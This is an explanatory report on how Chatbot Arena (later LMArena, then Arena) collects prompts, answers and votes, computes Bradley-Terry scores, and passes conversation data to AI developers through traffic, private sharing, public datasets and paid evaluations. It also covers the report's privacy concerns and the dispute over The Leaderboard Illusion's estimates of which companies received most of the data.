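# How Chatbot Arena conversations and votes reach AI developers and shape their later models

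## How Chatbot Arena works and where its data could enter a model

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site uses these votes to compute a leaderboard that leading AI companies widely cite. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

Every vote also adds to a collection of real questions, competing answers and human judgments. Developers, the companies and groups that build the models, need much the same kind of data to train an assistant. Whether Arena's data ends up in later models depends first on what the site records and which training steps could use it.

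### From research project to company

LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in April 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first leaderboard on 3 May in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), using about a week of votes. The group's own chatbot, Vicuna, came first. LMSYS ran the site alongside its other projects until September 2024, when it gave the platform a separate website (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the project became a company called LMArena, which announced $100 million in seed funding the following month. One of the investors, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, described what the company was building as "one of the most valuable data assets in AI". Moore had just put money into the company, so his remark calls for some caution, but it shows what investors thought they were buying. In January 2026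 the company shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users.

Arena earns its money from a paid evaluation service, which it opened to developers and other businesses in September 2025. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers, so some of the developers that Arena ranks also pay it. Annualized revenue had passed $100 million by 29 June 2026, according to the chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. That figure projects the pace at the time over a full year, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, notes that the income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. Arena has also raised money from investors. LMArena's *Fueling the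 World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* announced a further $150 million in January 2026, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports another $200 million in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

The latest totals, from the same June 2026 post by Angelopoulos, are more than 700 million conversations, more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million visitors a month. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some visitors never vote and partly because some modes of the site have no voting.

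### One battle and the record it leaves

Suppose a visitor asks for a cover letter for a nursing job. The platform starts a comparison, called a battle, by drawing two models at random and showing their answers as Model A and Model B. The draw favours pairs of similar strength, because those take the most votes to separate (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). If neither letter is clearly better, the visitor can ask for changes, and the same two models answer again. The visitor then chooses one of four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad.

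The platform shows the models' names only after the visitor votes. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some of the names are codenames, because developers also test unreleased versions of their models, known as private variants, on the site. If the visitor keeps typing in the same chat, the platform draws a new pair of models for the next answer, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes.

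Each battle leaves a record of the visitor's prompt, both answers, any later turns, the vote and the names of the two models. LMSYS (2024) says the vote data it shares contains prompts, answers, the model behind each answer, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1,799,991 battles up to August 2024. The log omits the text of the conversations, but for each battle it gives the time, the language of the prompt, the number of turns, the length of the prompt and answers, and flags for code, mathematics and refusals. It also includes a scrambled identifier for the voter, which LMSYS derived from the network address, so a researcher can follow what is probably one person across many battles.

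The 243,329 battles that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 were mostly short, averaging 1.3 turns, with about 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt and 269 per answer. English made up 77% of the conversations and Chinese 5%, with every other language below 2%. The battles came from about 90,000 users, whereas an earlier preference dataset from Anthropic had more conversations but drew on only 143 people. The Anthropic prompts were also much shorter, at about 19 tokens. At the time, developers would have had few open sources of comparable breadth for learning what the public asks chatbots, in the public's own words.

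Besides records from battles, Arena collects prompts for research from Side by Side mode, where the visitor chooses both models by name, and Direct mode, where the visitor talks to a single model without voting. Neither mode affects the leaderboard. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it collects each prompt partly to "shape the development of AI models".

### How votes become a score

A raw percentage of wins would make a poor ranking, because one model may have faced weak opponents and another strong ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

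P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If three models have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, the first should beat the second in 6 of 8 battles, or 75%, and the second should beat the third in 2 of 3. The formula also predicts that the first would beat the third in 6 of 7, or about 86%, even if the two have never met. One leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models when many pairs have few battles or none.

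Nobody knows the models' strengths in advance, so a program estimates them by looking for the set of strengths that would have made the recorded votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

The public Arena score is the same strength on a more familiar scale. Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which puts them in the range of Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. On the Elo scale the coefficient is the base-10 logarithm of the strength:

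score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ π.

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. The three models above would score about 1311, 1120 and 1000. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 50 points to every model would not change them.

Gaps near the top of the table are usually much smaller than 400 points. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo stood at 1217 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1153, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). With a 64-point gap, GPT-4 Turbo should win about 59% of the time. Chiang and colleagues counted the battles between the two models up to January 2024 and found that GPT-4 Turbo had won 68%. The dates differ, and the treatment of ties may too, but some mismatch is expected because a single rating summarises a model's results against every opponent.

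Until December 2023, LMSYS computed Elo ratings, which change after every game and give recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a language model's ability doesn't change while its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which uses all battles at once and ignores their order. The new method works badly if a company changes a model without changing its name. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4, and when it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152.

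Every score has a margin of error. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model, which is the range from the best to the worst rank it could have given these margins. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied, even if one is listed above the other.

The code that LMArena published for its leaderboard can produce a basic ranking from three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. It doesn't need the prompts and answers, but they are most of what makes the data valuable to a developer who wants to train a model.

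### Where a prompt, an answer and a vote could enter

It takes separate evidence to show that a developer could see Arena data, that it kept the data, that it trained on the data, and that its model changed as a result. Claims about Arena data and training often conflate these steps. The discussion below covers only what is technically possible.

A language model first learns to predict text from very large collections of documents. At that stage, it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Further training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. The classic form of post-training has three steps.

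The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with the answers the model should give, then adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. An Arena prompt could serve as the question and an Arena answer as the target, whether it came from the developer's own model or a competitor's. The developer could use the votes to select only winning answers. But a win shows only that one answer beat the other, so a developer might well prefer to keep the prompt and have a stronger model or a human expert write a new answer.

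Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. The usual training method assumes that

P(answer a beats answer b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the reward model's number. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with answers in place of models. A decisive Arena battle fits it almost without conversion: there is one prompt, there are two answers, and the vote is the label. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization. It takes the same kind of data.

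"Both are bad" votes are harder to use, partly because they name no winner. Chen and colleagues also found that, for pairs of models that never changed, the share of these votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. So a developer could probably mix "A is better" votes from different months without much trouble, but "both are bad" votes from 2023 and 2024 reflect different standards.

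The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much during this step. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the result can often replace the reward model. Either way, the only outside data this step needs is prompts. Arena conversations could supply these even without votes, which is why the 700 million conversations matter as well as the 82 million votes.

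| Part of the record | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question in a training example | The question that both answers address | The task that the model practises |
| Answers | Targets to imitate | The pair to compare | Not needed, since the model writes its own |
| Vote | A filter on which answers to imitate | The label | Indirect, through the reward model |

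A visitor's follow-up messages can enter a model wherever the first prompt can, and they sometimes include a judgment of the previous answer. For example, a reply that the code does not run is useful feedback even without a vote.

A developer could also benefit from Arena without training on any battles. It could study Arena prompts to decide what other training data to buy or write, or test several private variants and release the one with the highest score.

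## How a conversation travels from the user to a developer

Arena conversations reach developers by four routes. Arena must send each message to the models that will answer it, so whoever runs those models receives it within moments. Arena also shares records privately with developers whose models it tests, and it publishes some conversations as datasets. Since September 2025, it has also sold evaluations that include samples of the feedback behind them.

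| Route | Who receives the data | When | The vote | The rival's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Whoever runs the model | While the visitor waits for an answer | No | Only in some later rounds of a chat |
| Private sharing | Developers whose models Arena tests | After enough votes, or on request | Yes, under the 2024 and 2025 policies | Probably, perhaps without the rival's name |
| Public datasets | Anyone who downloads them | Usually weeks or months later | Yes, except in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes, except in LMSYS-Chat-1M |
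| AI Evaluations | Paying customers | On a date agreed with the customer | Probably | Not specified |

### Traffic to the models

Most large developers run their own models and let other companies use them through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. When a visitor submits a prompt in a battle, Arena sends it to both models, so a developer that runs one of them receives the prompt without having to ask for it. No sharing policy could prevent this, because a model must receive a prompt to answer it.

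*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer in this position can collect every prompt that goes to its models. Many of the team work at Cohere, a developer that has several models on Arena and had kept such prompts. They analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere through its API between November 2024 and April 2025. Other developers could presumably have stored their traffic too, but Cohere's data doesn't show that they did.

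The company that runs a model receives the prompts users send to it, and that is not always the company that built it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a cloud company may then run the model for Arena. According to Singh and colleagues, the developer in that case often has to rely on public datasets or ask Arena for a sample.

Traffic includes messages that the other routes may miss. A developer receives prompts that nobody votes on, including those from Direct mode, and any follow-up questions or complaints. But it does not learn from the traffic which model its own was competing against or which one won.

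A developer may sometimes receive an answer written by another company's model, because Arena passes along earlier answers when a chat continues after a vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes how this works on the new site, which officially launched on 27 May 2025. If one answer won the previous round, Arena gives it to the next two models as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the screen. This design doesn't require Arena to tell the developer which model wrote the answer or whether it won.

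Votes after the first round of a chat are fairly common, making up roughly 30% of the votes that LMArena analysed. The longest chat in the data ran to 118 votes.

### Private sharing

LMSYS published its rules for testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, according to Arena. In the version updated on 31 May, LMSYS (2024) promised that once a test had gathered enough votes, the developer would get the model's rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes.

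Developers could also ask LMSYS for early access to data to improve their models. LMSYS would then share records that contained answers from the developer's own model, and it might label the rival model "anonymous". It described these records as a subset of the data it would later publish, which included the prompts, both answers and the votes. So the developer probably got the rival's answer even when it did not get the rival's name.

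Until 2025, the platform added a model it had tested before release to the leaderboard once the model had 2,000 votes. A 20% sample of those votes would cover 400 battles. A developer that ran the model itself would already have received all 2,000 prompts, plus every prompt on which nobody voted, so the sample's main value would be the 400 votes and the rival models' answers.

LMSYS said it published only 20% of its data to avoid overfitting, in which a model gets better at a particular test without getting better in general, and the related problem of test questions leaking into training data. Both concerns are sensible, but the limit never applied to the prompts sent to models during conversations, so it did little to keep prompts from developers that ran their own models. For them, it mostly restricted how many labelled comparisons they got. Developers whose models ran on someone else's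 servers faced the limit on prompts as well.

### How the sharing policy changed

Singh and colleagues cite a December 2024 policy that let developers request 20% of the data involving their models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (April 2025) also put the share that went back to developers at 20%, but it is unclear whether this meant 20% of all battles, of each developer's own battles, or of the data that the platform had published. Another LMArena post from mid-2025 mentions only "a percentage of the collected data".

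A longer revision of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, refers to changes that took effect in June and July 2025. It still allows developers testing unreleased models to receive samples of up to 20% of votes, but it leaves out two sentences from the 2024 version. One had described the private data as a subset of the public data, and the other had committed LMArena to publishing it later. Outside researchers therefore no longer have LMArena's assurance that they will eventually see whatever a developer receives on request.

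In the same revision, LMArena changed what it promised to publish. The 2024 policy had promised periodic releases of 20% of the vote data, with prompts and answers. From 1 July 2025, LMArena instead promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. It said it might also publish some of the prompts and answers if the users had consented. The change helped people who wanted to check the leaderboard, but it less clearly helped those who wanted to study the conversations or train models on them.

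Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) omits the percentage. Arena says there that it shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models, "to help them improve their models". It no longer mentions a request from the developer or an "anonymous" label for the rival. The same clause appears in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version online in October 2026.

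The current policy gives no upper limit on how much data Arena shares, but the wording alone does not show that the practice changed. Arena may now share more than 20%, or it may only have shortened the page. "Conversation data" could mean complete battles with votes, or just prompts and answers.

### Public datasets

Anyone can use the public route, including developers that have never had a model on Arena. These are the main releases with the text of conversations:

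| Dataset | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 33,000 conversations | Released July 2023, with battles from April to June | Both answers, the vote, model names, time, language, an anonymised user ID and tags for harmful content |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Released September 2023 | One million conversations with 25 models, without votes |
| 55,000 preferences | Released 2024 | Prompts, both answers and votes |
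| 100,000 preferences | Battles from June to August 2024 | Prompts, both answers, votes, and language and category tags |
| 140,000 preferences | Battles from 17 April to 25 July 2025 | Full conversations, votes, model names, category tags and a session ID |

The smallest set, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, was already useful for training. It is the source of the fields in the table and contains conversations from about 13,000 IP addresses (the network addresses of visitors' devices), with answers from 20 models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Any developer could download its competitors' answers together with users' votes on them. When LMSYS released the set, it listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training that uses a reward model, as one possible use.

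LMSYS-Chat-1M is much larger but contains no votes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected its conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses, partly through Arena and partly through a demonstration site for Vicuna.

The licences also differ. To download LMSYS-Chat-1M, a user has to accept LMSYS's own licence agreement. LMSYS redacted some personal details from the published text, but also offered the raw conversations to people who filled in a form about their intended use. This made the dataset a partly private route too, since those people could get details that the public version left out.

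Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the licence for the set of 140,000 as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The licence doesn't stop a company from training on the data, but the developers whose models wrote the answers may have their own terms.

The published text covers only a small part of what Arena has collected. By April 2025, LMArena had released 1.5 million prompts and about 200,000 votes, which is under 7% of the more than 3 million votes in total and well short of the 20% in the 2024 policy. LMSYS published far more votes without the conversations, including the log of 1.8 million battles that Chen and colleagues used.

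The release of 140,000 conversations doesn't fit well with Arena's public statements. Arena says in its FAQ that it does not release full conversation logs, for reasons of privacy and method. Yet LMArena describes one field of the 2025 dataset as the entire conversation, including the prompts and answers from earlier rounds. Arena may mean that it doesn't publish every log, but a visitor could easily conclude that it never publishes a complete conversation.

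In 2026, Arena released the full history of its leaderboards. The dataset contains scores and publication dates but no conversations, so developers can use it to track how models improved but not to teach a model how to answer a prompt.

### Paid evaluations

LMArena gives customers of its AI Evaluations service a detailed assessment of how a model performs with Arena's users, and commits to a delivery date. To let customers audit the results, it also gives them "representative samples of feedback data", meaning samples with roughly the same mix of prompts and votes as the whole.

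LMArena did not say how large the samples are or which fields they contain. Customers probably receive at least some prompts, answers and votes, because an evaluation would be hard to audit without them. If so, a sample meant for auditing would also work as training data. The company presents the service as a way for customers to improve their models, which is a broader purpose than checking a score.

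The paid service and the private sharing may overlap. A developer that pays to test an unreleased model could receive conversation data under the testing policy and a sample under its contract, possibly containing the same records. LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method whether or not anyone pays, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. Neither promise guarantees every developer the same amount of data.

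### What visitors agree to

Visitors accept Arena's terms by using the site, even if they only browse. Under the *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), visitors keep ownership of their prompts but give Arena a permanent, irrevocable licence to use them for any legal purpose. Arena may pass this licence on to others. Visitors also acknowledge that the outside companies whose models answer them may use their content to develop and improve products.

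Arena warns that these companies may not have to keep the content confidential and may have their own rights to use or disclose it. It tells visitors to read each company's terms. This is difficult in a battle, because Arena names the models only after the vote, when both developers already have the visitor's messages.

Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since 16 December, is more explicit about developers. Arena may give them users' content for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) of 5 September already contained this clause. The content covers prompts, votes, and whether a visitor highlighted or copied an answer. Highlighting and copying could be valuable to a developer because someone who copies a cover letter, for example, probably found it useful, even if they never voted.

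Arena says it does not necessarily control what developers do with the information. Visitors in Europe and some US states can ask Arena to delete their personal data, subject to exceptions, but the company may be unable to verify the identity of someone without an account. Deletion by Arena would not remove every copy, because other people can save whatever Arena publishes. Arena disclaims responsibility for what they do with it.

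Visitors have therefore formally agreed to let developers use their conversations, but it is unclear how many realise this. People who come to the site for free access to leading models may not expect a message to one chatbot to end up in the training data of another.

### What removing personal data leaves behind

Arena runs automatic tools over its data before sharing it. In 2024, LMSYS named a Microsoft tool that detects personal information, and in April 2026 Arena named a similar one from Google. The current policy mentions only "tools". Such software is best at finding information with a recognisable form, like names, phone numbers and email addresses.

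A conversation can identify someone without any of these. The visitor who wanted a cover letter for a nursing job might have mentioned her specialty, her years of experience, the town and the one hospital there that was hiring. Even if a tool removed her name, a colleague could still recognise her from those details.

Linked records make this more likely. The 33,000-conversation set has an anonymised ID for each user, so a reader can collect everything one visitor wrote during those months. The session ID in the 2025 set connects all the votes from one continuous chat. In both cases, one revealing message may expose the others. LMSYS acknowledged that it was still working to improve the redaction in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

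Arena now makes more modest assurances about privacy. It once told visitors in its FAQ that shared data was always anonymous and never included personal information. In the current FAQ, Arena says it de-identifies the data it shares so that nobody can link it to users, and it mentions private evaluations with developers. Arena goes further in its privacy policy, warning that data it makes public may include personal information.

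The sharing policies describe this cleaning as a step before Arena releases its records, but they describe no similar step for live traffic. A model often can't answer well without the details, so the safest assumption is that the developer receives the message as the visitor typed it. The developer may well not see the visitor's IP address, since the request comes from Arena's servers, but Arena doesn't promise this in its privacy policy.

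For training, the removal of names makes little difference. The model can still learn from the question, the tone, both answers and the verdict.

### What developers may do with the traffic

Under Arena's terms, visitors give developers broad permission to use their conversations. But a developer must also follow its own terms and any contract with Arena, which may be stricter. Arena's public terms and policies don't specify what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI may each keep or train on, and refer visitors to the companies for that information.

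A company's rules for its own chatbot don't establish whether it trains on Arena conversations either. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but that setting is for people who use OpenAI's own services. Arena itself sends the visitor's request to OpenAI, and someone who has opted out in ChatGPT has no obvious way to carry that choice over to Arena.

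Intermediaries can offer more protection than this. DuckDuckGo runs a chat service that also passes messages to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, those companies do not train on the chats, and DuckDuckGo removes the user's IP address before sending a message. Arena has chosen a different arrangement, and its stated purpose includes helping developers improve their models.

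### One message on all four routes

Suppose a visitor types, "You're the dumbest bot I've ever used. Which company made you?" One of the two models is a private variant that developer X is testing under a codename, and the other is a released model from developer Y.

If each developer runs its own model, both receive the message immediately. X can probably tell that it came from Arena, since outsiders have no other way to reach the unreleased model. X also has its own model's reply, but not the one from Y's model. The message breaks Arena's terms, which ban abusive and offensive content. Arena reserves the right to remove such messages but doesn't commit to screening them first, and removing the message later would not take it back from X or Y.

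The visitor votes for Y's model and continues the conversation. Arena picks two more models and gives them Y's winning answer as context, presumably along with the insult that prompted it. If two other companies run these models, four developers now have the insult, but none of them has learned from the traffic how the visitor voted.

Once X's test has enough votes, Arena could include this battle in the data it privately shares with X. The tools that remove personal information would have nothing to remove, so X would get the insult word for word. Under the 2024 and 2025 policies, X could also get the vote and Y's answer, possibly with Y's model listed as "anonymous".

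If X has paid for an evaluation, the sample that comes with it might include the same battle. A representative sample should contain some rude messages if Arena's visitors send them. X could use the battle to check its score, use it to train its next model to handle insults better, or not use it, and X's having the record doesn't show which it did.

Months later, Arena might include the battle in a public dataset, which any other developer could download. The 2025 policy required the visitor's consent for this. If X never released the variant, Arena's rules at the time required replacing the model's name with "anonymous". But if the model had answered the visitor's question truthfully, its maker's name would still appear in the conversation.

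## How much Arena data each developer received

A few large companies received most of Arena's traffic in 2024 and early 2025. The best estimates come from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., NeurIPS 2025), which combined records of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of a group of academic and non-profit labs that includes Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The NeurIPS abstract kept the estimates for the top two companies but no longer named the companies.

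### Who did the study

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others came from Princeton, Stanford, the University of Waterloo, MIT, Allen AI and the University of Washington. Cohere's latest model, Command A, ranked 19th on Arena around the time the study came out, according to The Logic. The Decoder noted that Cohere may be among the companies that lose most from practices favouring larger US firms. Allen AI also has models on the leaderboard.

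The paper discloses Cohere's involvement. The Cohere team submitted a model called Aya Expanse in October 2024 and noticed that it appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models did. They asked Arena's organisers why in November, learned that some developers were testing several private variants at once, and eventually decided to study the platform systematically.

Cohere's interest in the results is a good reason to check the shares. This is fairly easy because they are based on the battle counts in LMArena's own leaderboard, which LMArena could recompute. In its public reply, LMArena disputed several of the study's claims but not the shares for OpenAI, Google or the four companies together.

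### What a share of the data means

Nobody measured how much data Arena transferred to each company. Singh and colleagues instead added up the battles played by each developer's public models and calculated each developer's share of the total. Because each battle has two models, they estimated that Arena's roughly 3 million votes corresponded to 6 million requests to models. Their percentages are therefore shares of those requests, and OpenAI's 20.4% comes to about 1.2 million.

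The paper sometimes calls these percentages shares of all prompts, which is slightly different, since two developers can receive the same prompt. Suppose there are N battles and a developer's models fill a share s of the 2N places. They then make 2sN appearances. If d is the share of battles in which both models belong to that developer, the share of all prompts it could see is

2s − d.

If a developer's models only ever face each other, d equals s and the developer receives a share s of the prompts. If they never face each other, d is zero and the developer receives a share of 2s, up to 100%. OpenAI's models therefore received between 20.4% and 40.8% of the prompts.

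Assuming that Arena fills the two places independently gives a rough guess within that range. The developer then misses a prompt only if both places go to other developers, so it sees 1 − (1 − s)² of the prompts. The last column of this table uses that formula.

| Models | Share of places | Possible share of prompts | Share if places were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% | 20.4% to 40.8% | 37% |
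| Google | 19.2% | 19.2% to 38.4% | 35% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | 62.8% | 62.8% to 100% | 86% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% | 29.7% to 59.4% | 51% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.8% | 8.8% to 17.6% | 17% |

The groups overlap, since Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models are open-weight. Arena also favors evenly matched pairs instead of drawing the two models independently. This probably makes a leading company's models meet each other somewhat more often and lowers that company's share of distinct prompts.

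Even so, at least 62.8% of the prompts that led to a vote went to a model from one of the four companies, and the true figure is probably much higher.

The estimates probably understate the shares of companies that tested many private variants, because LMArena appears to have removed battles with those variants from its published counts. The counts also leave out prompts on which nobody voted. The 29.7% figure, however, overstates how much data the developers of open-weight models received, since other companies run some of those models. These numbers also don't measure whether a company kept the data or trained on it.

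### How often Arena showed each model

Arena doesn't give every model the same chance of appearing in a battle, and Chen and colleagues note that it changes the odds as it adds and retires models. To see how the odds differed, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, or about 150 a day. For each model, they found the day when it appeared in the largest percentage of the sampled battles, counting only days with at least 100 sampled battles.

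| Model | Developer | Battles on its busiest day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| enigma (private variant) | Google | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 16 of 151 | 10.6% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Cohere | 6 of 148 | 4.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen AI | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |
| margherita-plain (private variant) | Reka | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |
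| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 3 of 175 | 1.7% |

These rates are percentages of battles, and each battle has places for two models, so 34% of battles is 17% of places. Each rate is also a developer's highest daily rate, measured from a small sample. With 34 appearances in 100 battles, the true rate that day could plausibly have been from about 25% to 43%. A company with many models also has more chances to record an unusually high day than Reka, which had only one model in the sample. The tenfold gap between the highest and lowest developers is therefore an unreliable estimate of the usual gap, but it is too large to be only chance.

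The highest rate was for an unreleased Google model on 31 January 2025. Another private Google variant, goblin, appeared in 36 of the 152 battles sampled that day. Together, the two models filled 29% of the places in those battles, and between 34% and 58% of the battles included at least one of them.

LMArena says the amounts differed because it deliberately showed some models more often. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company says it favoured the best models, whoever made them, because this improved users' experience. In an earlier post, it said it also favoured new models so that their scores would settle quickly.

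The rates mostly fit this explanation. Anthropic's new Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about nine times as often as its older Claude 3 Opus, and one of Cohere's private variants reached 10.9%, well above Aya Expanse. But novelty doesn't explain every difference. OLMo 2 32B was also new in March 2025, yet it appeared about a third as often as Gemma 3, possibly because Gemma was the stronger model.

So the differences could have arisen without favouritism towards particular companies. Either way, the developers that already had the best models received the most prompts. If they used those prompts to improve their next models, Arena would have shown those models more often too.

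Singh and colleagues also accuse Arena of breaking its own policy, but this claim is less clear. They say the December 2024 policy committed Arena to a consistent sampling rate across models, yet in an appendix they cite the same policy as giving new models more weight. The policy could do both if "consistent" meant applying the same rule to every developer, but developers would still receive very unequal amounts of data.

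### More variants, more prompts

A developer can also increase its share of prompts by entering more models. When Cohere tested private variants for the study, its share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, so each extra variant added about as much as the first.

The sampled battles give a rough check. On 11 March 2025, three of Cohere's variants made 41 appearances in 150 sampled battles. Together they would have received between 14% and 27% of that day's prompts, depending on how often they faced each other.

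Meta tested at least 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. On 12 March, three of these (consolidation, deep-inertia and goose) filled 59 of the 304 places in the sample, or 19%. A developer receives prompts as well as a score from every variant it tests, even if it never releases that variant.

Private variants also take battles from other models. The number of daily battles is limited, and Arena gave private variants high sampling weights because they were new. Singh and colleagues point out that a burst of private testing can therefore sharply reduce the traffic to models already on the leaderboard.

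LMArena rejected the charge that only large labs could test unreleased models privately. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That suggests Cohere had fair access by then, though Cohere did not test any private variants until it began experiments for the study. Being allowed to submit many variants is also of little use to a small lab that has only one model to enter.

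### Which models stayed

A model stops receiving prompts once Arena retires it. LMArena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer from 3 March to 23 April 2025. They describe all 205 as "silently deprecated", meaning Arena had cut their sampling rates to almost nothing without telling the developers.

The count of 205 seems too high. The paper also reports that 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models were either on the official list or inactive, which comes to about 205 models in total. The 205 therefore appear to include models that LMArena had openly retired. The number that disappeared without being listed was probably closer to 160, which is still more than three times the number on the official list.

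Retiring old models is reasonable, and sometimes a developer forces it by shutting down access. But even the small gap between retirement rates of 80% and 88% changed the mix of models that remained. Proprietary models made up about half of the 243 models, but about 24 of the 38 that were still active. Those 38 shared nearly all the new traffic to public models.

The rule for retiring a model was hard to audit. Under the policy the study cites, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three developers offered a strictly better model at the same or a lower price. This wording doesn't specify whether a model had to meet one condition or both, or which price counted for a model that anyone could download for free.

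### How many of the battles involved open models

The study estimates that fully open-source models received 8.8% of the data. LMArena's main objection to the data estimates is that this figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena's own statistics, published on 27 April 2025, put open models at 40.9%.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues sorted models by licence, counting those with licences that allow almost any use, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, as open source, and those with more restrictive licences, such as Meta's for Llama, as open-weight. The paper reports the two groups separately, but their figures add up to 38.5%, only 2.4 percentage points below LMArena's total. The proprietary share ranged from 54.3% to 70.1% over the period, so different dates could easily explain the remaining gap.

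The 8.8% figure is a fair measure of the share of traffic that went to models with permissive licences, but LMArena was right that it is a poor measure for open models as a whole.

LMArena elsewhere described its figure as "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model", but it probably meant a share of places, as the study did. Read literally, the description would conflict with the study. If open models filled 38.5% of places and Arena drew the two places in each battle independently, about 62% of battles would involve at least one open model. The percentage could fall to 41% only if open models almost always played each other.

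Neither total shows much about how the data was spread among companies. Llama and Gemma are open models, but their developers, Meta and Google, are both in the group with 62.8%. Arena could therefore raise the open share by showing Llama more often, without sending any more prompts to universities or start-ups.

### What the authors proposed and what Arena changed

On sampling, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to adopt a method that LMSYS itself had designed in 2024. It chooses the pair of models for which one more battle would most reduce the uncertainty. If a pair has played n battles and its results have variance v, the chance of choosing it is proportional to

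√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1)).

Up to a constant, the first term is the current margin of error and the second is the margin after one more battle. If the variances are equal, a pair with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be sampled as one with 400. The authors had seen no evidence that Arena was using this rule.

The rule would stop Arena from showing a leading model thousands of extra times after its score had settled. But developers would still receive unequal amounts of data, because a company that kept entering new models would keep getting more battles. Visitors would also see weaker models more often, which LMArena wanted to avoid. The proposed limit of three private variants per developer at a time would do more to restrict the number of entries.

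*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that Arena group models as proprietary, open-weight or open-source and retire the bottom 30% of each group once the rankings had settled. It also called for a complete public list of retired models and regular reports on how often Arena showed each model.

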